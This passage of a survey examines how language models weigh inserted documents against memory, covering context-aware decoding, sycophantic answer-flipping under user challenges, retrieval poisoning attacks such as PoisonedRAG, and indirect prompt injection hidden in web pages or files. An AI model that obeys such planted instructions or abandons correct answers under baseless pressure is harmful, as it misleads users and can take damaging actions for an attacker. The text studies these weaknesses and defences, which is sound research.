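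Steering changed few answers. With the largest model, steering towards the notice worked for 10.5% of eligible answers on one set of coding problems and 5.7% on the other. The best result for any model was 23.9%. A vector from the factual questions had an overall success rate of 12.6% on code with the largest model. The abstract presents this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate itself. Because steering is an intervention, it provides causal evidence that the direction has an influence, though a small one. The measure checks only whether the code contains the function, so a program broken by steering could count as a success.

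### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD) leaves the activations alone and changes the scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for each token, once with the document in the prefix and once without it. Let $p_c(y)$ and $p_0(y)$ be the probabilities of token $y$ in the two runs. CAD favours tokens that the document made more likely:

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p_c(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{a}$$

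Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples. A logit differs from the log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants, so the new score is

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+a)\,z_c(y) - a\,z_0(y)$$

where $z_c$ and $z_0$ are the logits with and without the document. With $a = 0$, this is ordinary decoding.

Suppose a model learned that *The Origin of Species* came out in 1869, and a document gives the right year, 1859. With made-up logits and $a = 1$, the scores are:

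| | 1869 (memory) | 1859 (document) | Preferred year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 4 | 1 | 1869 |
| With the document | 3 | 2.5 | 1869 |
| CAD | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4 | 1859 |

The document narrows the gap, but 1869 is still more likely under ordinary decoding. Under CAD, the lead of 1859 over 1869 is $-0.5(1+a) + 3a = -0.5 + 2.5a$, so 1859 becomes more likely once $a$ exceeds 0.2. If these were the only two candidates, setting $a = 1$ would raise the probability of 1859 from 38% to 88%.

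Now swap the years, so that the model learned 1859 and a false document says 1869. The numbers stay the same. Ordinary decoding prefers the right year, with a probability of 62%, and CAD gives the wrong one a probability of 88%. To see why, let $d(y)$ be the amount that the document adds to the logit of $y$, so that $z_c = z_0 + d$. The score becomes

$$z_0(y) + (1+a)\,d(y)$$

CAD multiplies the document's effect by $1+a$, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is true.

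Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, the questions whose passages Longpre and colleagues altered by swapping names. With $a = 1$, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test counts the false name as the right answer, so a higher score means the model followed the passage more often. CAD also raised the score on the unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

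A fixed $a$ can do harm when the document and the model agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, therefore set it separately for each token, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_c)$$

$\mathrm{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, $a_t$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For long outputs, Wang and colleagues keep $a_t$ at 0.3 or above, because the opening words are often so generic that the document hardly affects them.

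With Llama 3 8B, CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9% but lowered it on TriviaQA, where the passages are genuine, from 85.7% to 40.2%. AdaCAD scored 62.3% on NQ-Swap and 82.5% on TriviaQA, so it kept about half of CAD's gain and avoided most of the loss. But $a_t$ is never negative, so AdaCAD can only push towards the document, even when the document is false, and it pushes hardest when the two sources disagree most.

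Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, allow a push in either direction. They write the score as

$$(1-\tau)\,z_0(y) + \tau\,z_c(y)$$

which is CAD when $\tau = 1 + a$. Values below 1 move the score back towards memory. Their method, ARR, compares the highest token probability in each run. If the run with the document is more confident, $\tau$ is $1 + s$, and otherwise it is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the divergence between the runs.

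They first tested which facts each model knew, then paired the facts with true or false documents. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model and method | Memory wrong, document true | Memory right, document false | Memory right, document true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAD | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
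| Llama 3 8B, ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Even with ordinary decoding, the models dropped nearly every answer they had correctly remembered when a document gave a false one. When a document named Lyon as the capital of France, they answered Lyon without CAD. CAD scored low with true documents partly because of the form of its answers. Llama often went on to copy the passage, while Qwen stopped too soon and wrote "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming".

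ARR is the only method here that protects correct memories to any useful extent, but it still lost at least two thirds of them. It relies on the model's confidence, and a clearly written false document can make a model very confident. With true documents, ARR corrected slightly fewer wrong memories than ordinary decoding in three of the four models, and Qwen's score on Natural Questions fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. Jiang and colleagues also found that AdaCAD did worse on average than ordinary decoding with three of the four models, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.4 points, so AdaCAD's advantage seems to depend on the models and the set-up.

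A document can also cause an error without contradicting the model. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give the example of a model that knew the US had normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. A passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978 made it answer 1978. Their method, NWCAD, chooses between the two runs at each token:

1. If the runs are similar and the one without the document is confident, it uses that run's scores unchanged.
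2. Otherwise, if the run with the document has a clear favourite, it uses that run.
3. If neither condition holds, it falls back on a variant of CAD.

The fallback handled only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it made almost no difference in a small test, so most of the benefit comes from choosing a source rather than exaggerating the difference between sources. But the benefit may be modest. In that test, which had 100 questions of each type, misleading passages lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and NWCAD raised it only to 31%. The "no worse" in the name is guaranteed only if the first rule applies at every token.

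### Training a model to rely on context

Training can change the balance permanently. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained Google's T5 and PaLM models to follow relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the trained model $M'$ should satisfy

$$M'(c + q) = \begin{cases} \text{the passage's answer} & \text{if } c \text{ is relevant} \\ M(q) & \text{if } c \text{ is irrelevant} \end{cases}$$

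where $M(q)$ is the original model's answer without a passage. The training data include passages with a false answer swapped in, and the model has to give that answer. With irrelevant passages, the target is what the model already believed, even if it was wrong. Training it to give the correct answer there would teach it that passages can be ignored.

A passage counts as relevant if it implies an answer, whether or not the answer is true. In one example, the question is which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the passage has been altered to give the Rolling Stones as the answer. The original model answers correctly from memory with Pink Floyd, while the trained model follows the passage, as intended, and answers the Rolling Stones.

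Later methods make a similar trade. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer reasons from a false passage to a false conclusion. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a model that trains mostly on answers it already knows learns to rely on memory and neglect the passage, and adding examples with false passages counteracts this. That may help explain why later training made some model families more reliant on memory and others less in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests.

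### Switching a method on partway through an answer

Training affects every token, so a controller can't switch it on only when it inserts a document. The other methods act while the model computes each token, so a controller could start them at the insertion and stop them afterwards. Yu and colleagues point out this advantage for scaling attention heads.

CAD looks the easiest to adapt. The controller would keep two versions of the prefix, one with the inserted document and one without, and run the model on both. Both versions would contain the model's own text so far, including any slip such as 1869. If the effects of the slip and the document on the logits add up, CAD strengthens the document's influence and leaves the slip's unchanged. This should help a true document overcome both what the model learned and what it has just written. AdaCAD, ARR and NWCAD use the same two runs.

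The obstacle to using JuICE and steering is finding the right heads or direction. The researchers found theirs using documents placed before short answers or programs, and the same settings may not work in the middle of a long reasoning trace. All the experiments in this section supply the document before the answer starts. Tsui's experiment comes closest to testing an intervention on unfinished output, and it found that subtracting the conversational-role direction made models correct planted errors more often.

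These methods also need more access to the model than inserting text does. CAD and its variants need the logits from both runs, and scaling heads or steering needs the activations. When Tao and Agrawal tested GPT-5.2, they could compare its answers with and without a document, but they couldn't run CAD or NWCAD because the API doesn't expose the model's logits.

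## What happens when the inserted text is wrong?

Context-aware decoding strengthens a document's influence whether or not the document is true, and most other ways of making a model accept corrections carry the same risk. A verifier may flag a correct line, a user may misremember a fact, a search may return an outdated page, or someone may plant false text on purpose. Suppose the model correctly writes 1859 in the Darwin answer, and then an objection to the year is inserted. If the model changes the year, the intervention has caused an error.

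### The FlipFlop experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested how easily models change their answers when challenged. A model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer, right or wrong, with one of five fixed phrases that contained no evidence. The experiment, called FlipFlop, covered ten models, seven tasks and 67,640 conversations.

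| Challenge | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| User with a doctorate disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |

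On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but accuracy still fell because more of their original answers were right, and because a changed wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can still be wrong. GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers, and Claude 1.3 changed 59.9%. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60%.

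### Challenges to newer models

Newer models still abandon right answers when challenged, though some rarely do. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged each right answer eight times in a row. Their counts imply that GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 5% of its right answers at least once and GPT-5.1 abandoned 6%, compared with 40% for DeepSeek-R1 and 52% for Claude 4.5. Many of the models later returned to the right answer. Claude 4.5 was still right 86.3% of the time, averaged over the eight rounds.

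Challenges were most effective when they named a specific wrong answer. Claiming to be an expert was usually least effective, whereas in FlipFlop the user with a doctorate had been quite persuasive.

An argument for a wrong answer can mislead a model more than bare disagreement can. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options on MMLU's exam questions, then showed each argument to a model that had answered correctly. With reasoning switched off, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. Controllers that write objections in the model's own voice, as the SymPy checker does, may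 therefore make false objections more persuasive.

A model's score also depends on the kind of challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models with and without a challenge, to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, the models most affected by a user who stated the opposite opinion were not generally the ones most affected by a user who only questioned the answer (the correlation between the two rankings was about zero). GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more after questioning.

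### Do reasoning and confidence protect right answers?

Eight of Li and colleagues' nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older non-reasoning model. However, the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared models within the same family and found that versions optimised for reasoning gave in less, by up to 21.6%.

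Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test suggests why results vary. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies ended with the right answer, so it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse. In one reply, it said it was recalculating but showed no working and gave a new wrong value.

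Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model's trace stays correct under pressure but its final answer does not. A verifier that checks only the trace would miss the wrong answer.

Adding confidence scores helped less. Li and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities of each answer's tokens and added it to each earlier reply in the conversation. GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.5% without scores, 98.3% with them and 98.9% with random scores. Li and colleagues suggest reasons why random scores might work better, but the differences are so small that the scores may have had no effect. In their tests, confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.57.

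### Resistance also blocks true corrections

A model that never changed its answers would resist every false correction, but it would also ignore every true one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, therefore measured how models respond to both. Each of 23 open-weight models answered a question alone and was then told that four other models had all given a different answer, which was sometimes wrong and sometimes right.

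| Benchmark | Right answers kept when the others were wrong (%) | Wrong answers corrected when the others were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 41.1 | 70.0 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 17.8 | 94.3 |

Models deferred most to inserted text about obscure facts, which they were least able to check. They therefore accept true corrections most readily on the same facts where false corrections do the most damage.

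Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to make models resist wrong answers. The prompts that clearly protected right answers also made models reject more true corrections. With the strongest prompt, called Reflection, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer of the true corrections. Reflection would therefore do more good than harm only if false challenges to right answers were about twice as common as true corrections of wrong ones.

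The one exception was having the model reason through the question before answering, and this helped only on subjects where it could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On those subjects, the share of right answers it kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of true corrections it accepted rose by 9.6 points. Neither share changed detectably on subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the model independent evidence, which it can't do for a date the model never learned.

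Frontier models show the same trade-off. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a mixture of true and false suggestions that contradicted their answers. Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also much harder to correct. It adopted 21% of suggestions from a user, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, and 27% of suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

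Shapira and colleagues also removed a small set of weights that made open-weight models defer to users. This weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources too, but left their other abilities largely intact. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that unjustified and justified changes of mind rely on overlapping parts of the network. Training or prompting against one often reduced the other.

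It is less clear whether models are easier to mislead than to correct. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers' opinions were mixed and 62.9% when all six peers were wrong, an increase of 47 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when opinions were mixed and 51.5% when all six peers were right, an increase of 19 points.

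But half of the mixed group supported the right answer, so the starting rate was low for harm and high for repair. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are much closer together. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time in both directions. Questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planted documents

An attacker who plants text in the collection a model searches can choose both the question to target and the false answer. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), with five planted texts per target question among millions of documents, the model gave the attacker's answer to those questions 90% of the time. The defences tested in the paper were insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks with only one planted text per question.

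Planted text can mislead a model only if it is retrieved and the model then accepts it. In ClashEval, GPT-4o gave up most of its correct answers when a false passage contradicted them, which suggests that the second condition is often easy to meet. Shapira and colleagues tested false answers from different sources and found those returned by a lookup tool especially persuasive, and most search agents receive their evidence from tools.

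Active retrieval may increase the risk because every extra search is another chance to retrieve a planted document. Systems such as FLARE also search when the model is unsure, which is when it may be easiest to mislead. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model's own repeated answers were divided than when they always agreed. Being easier to sway also helps the model when the document is right.

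One defence, used in *RevPRAG* (2024), is to look for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, but closed models don't provide access to these. Retrieving more documents may dilute a planted one, as related passages did in ClashEval, but an attacker can plant several. Comparing sources should help more, provided that they are independent.

### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted document can also contain instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or file that the model later reads, rather than sending them to the model directly.

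An inserted instruction can change the task itself, including what an agent searches for, which tools it uses and where it sends information, whereas a false date for Darwin's book mainly affects answers about that book. Fact-checking offers little protection because a command is neither true nor false, and every factual statement around it may be accurate. An agent could give the user a correct answer and still take a harmful action.

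The underlying weakness is that the model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark a passage as data, but the model has to learn to treat it that way. In the SEP test described earlier, models often followed harmless, unrelated instructions in the material they were given, even with reminders in both the prompt and the trace.

Developers can limit the damage with controls outside the model. They can deny an agent access to private data when it reads untrusted pages, and have a controller require approval before any action that is hard to undo. These limits still apply if the model follows a hidden instruction.

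### Calculating the net effect

Suppose a verifier checks each answer once and inserts an objection whenever it finds a fault. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the verifier flags, and $r$ the share of those that the model then repairs. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that the verifier flags, and $b$ the share of those that the model then spoils. The change in accuracy is

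$$\Delta = e\,d\,r - (1-e)\,f\,b$$

If a model gets 40% of answers wrong, the verifier flags half of those, and the model corrects 30% of the flagged ones, the gain is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 6 percentage points. If the verifier also flags 10% of the right answers and the model makes 20% of those wrong, the loss is $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 1.2 points. Overall, accuracy rises by 4.8 points, from 60% to 64.8%.

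Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

$$f^* = \frac{e}{1-e} \cdot \frac{d\,r}{b}$$

As the base model improves, $e/(1-e)$ shrinks, so the verifier must raise fewer false alarms. In the table, $d$, $r$ and $b$ stay at the values above.

| Answers wrong at first (%) | Break-even false-alarm rate (%) | Net effect with 10% false alarms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50.0 | +4.8 |
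| 20 | 18.8 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.7 |

A verifier that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one. Making the model more receptive doesn't solve this, because if training doubles both $r$ and $b$, it also doubles any net harm.

Checking an answer many times during generation makes the requirement stricter. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of $g$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is $1-(1-g)^n$. With 50 checks and a rate of 1% per check, about 39% of correct answers would receive a false objection. To stay below the 8.3% in the table, each check would need a rate of about 0.17%. Real checks are not fully independent, but a verifier that interrupts a long trace still needs a much lower false-alarm rate per check than one that checks only the final answer.

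### What the terms look like in practice

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation and measures its terms. The system it describes checks chemical claims against databases and inserts the correct value when it finds an error. For molecular formulas, 22% of the models' claims were wrong, the system flagged 82% of those, and the models corrected 97% of the flagged ones. If false alarms are ignored, the equation predicts that 4.5% of the claims would still be wrong, and the measured figure was 4%.

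Repair was this easy because the inserted text contained the answer. For formation energies, Polat and colleagues added a second detector that checked repeated answers for disagreement. It raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The detector didn't supply the correct values, and it also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers.

A verifier's reference data can also be wrong for the question. Polat and colleagues checked the models' values for band gaps, a property of materials, against a database, and 116 looked wrong. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values, while the database contained calculated values that are systematically too low. On physical constants, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started at 100%, so the system could not improve their scores, and it lowered them to 97.1% and 94.3%. Updating an old reference value eliminated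 these drops.

Many other studies report only two combined rates: the share $R$ of wrong answers that end up right and the share $H$ of right answers that end up wrong. In the notation above, $R = dr$ and $H = fb$ if only flagged answers change. The intervention helps as long as initial accuracy is below

$$a^* = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both rates for models that revised their answers without outside information. *AMTFV* (2026) measured them for three systems that check maths solutions with programs or software tools. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave right and wrong answers the same challenge, without evidence. The last column is calculated from these papers' rates.

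| Intervention | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Helps if initial accuracy is below (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMTFV | 18.4 | 2.8 | 87 |
| ProgCo-Py, an earlier checker that uses Python tools | 12.2 | 4.2 | 74 |
| ProgCo, an earlier program-based checker | 9.4 | 3.7 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B revising reading-comprehension answers | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B revising GSM8K answers | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 |
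| Challenge without evidence, small Qwen model | 12.5 | 41.8 | 23 |
| Challenge without evidence, small Llama model | 14.0 | 43.1 | 25 |

For the two larger Llama models, the change in accuracy depended heavily on initial accuracy. Both models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, and the 8-billion-parameter model changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at 17.4% and had far more wrong answers to correct. The 70-billion-parameter model started at 89.3% and fell by 1.1 points. The smaller model's starting score is very low for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, so some of its apparent corrections may come from a poor format for the first answer.

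The thresholds depend on the model as well as the method. As a model improves, its remaining errors are probably harder to repair, but it may also defend its right answers better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the ratio of $H$ to $R$ fell with model size and reached about 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters. At that ratio, a baseless challenge still lowers accuracy for any model that is right more than half the time. By contrast, according to *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark called SycEval found that rebuttals to maths and medical answers changed more of them from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

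These rates all come from finished answers. In Theron's experiment with confidence tags in unfinished answers, marking correct steps as doubtful could hurt about as much as marking faulty steps helped.

A trigger that leaves right answers alone could avoid some of this damage, but Zhang's results show that such triggers can be unreliable. Revising every reading-comprehension answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers chosen by a classifier raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only those the classifier chose left it at 56.1%.
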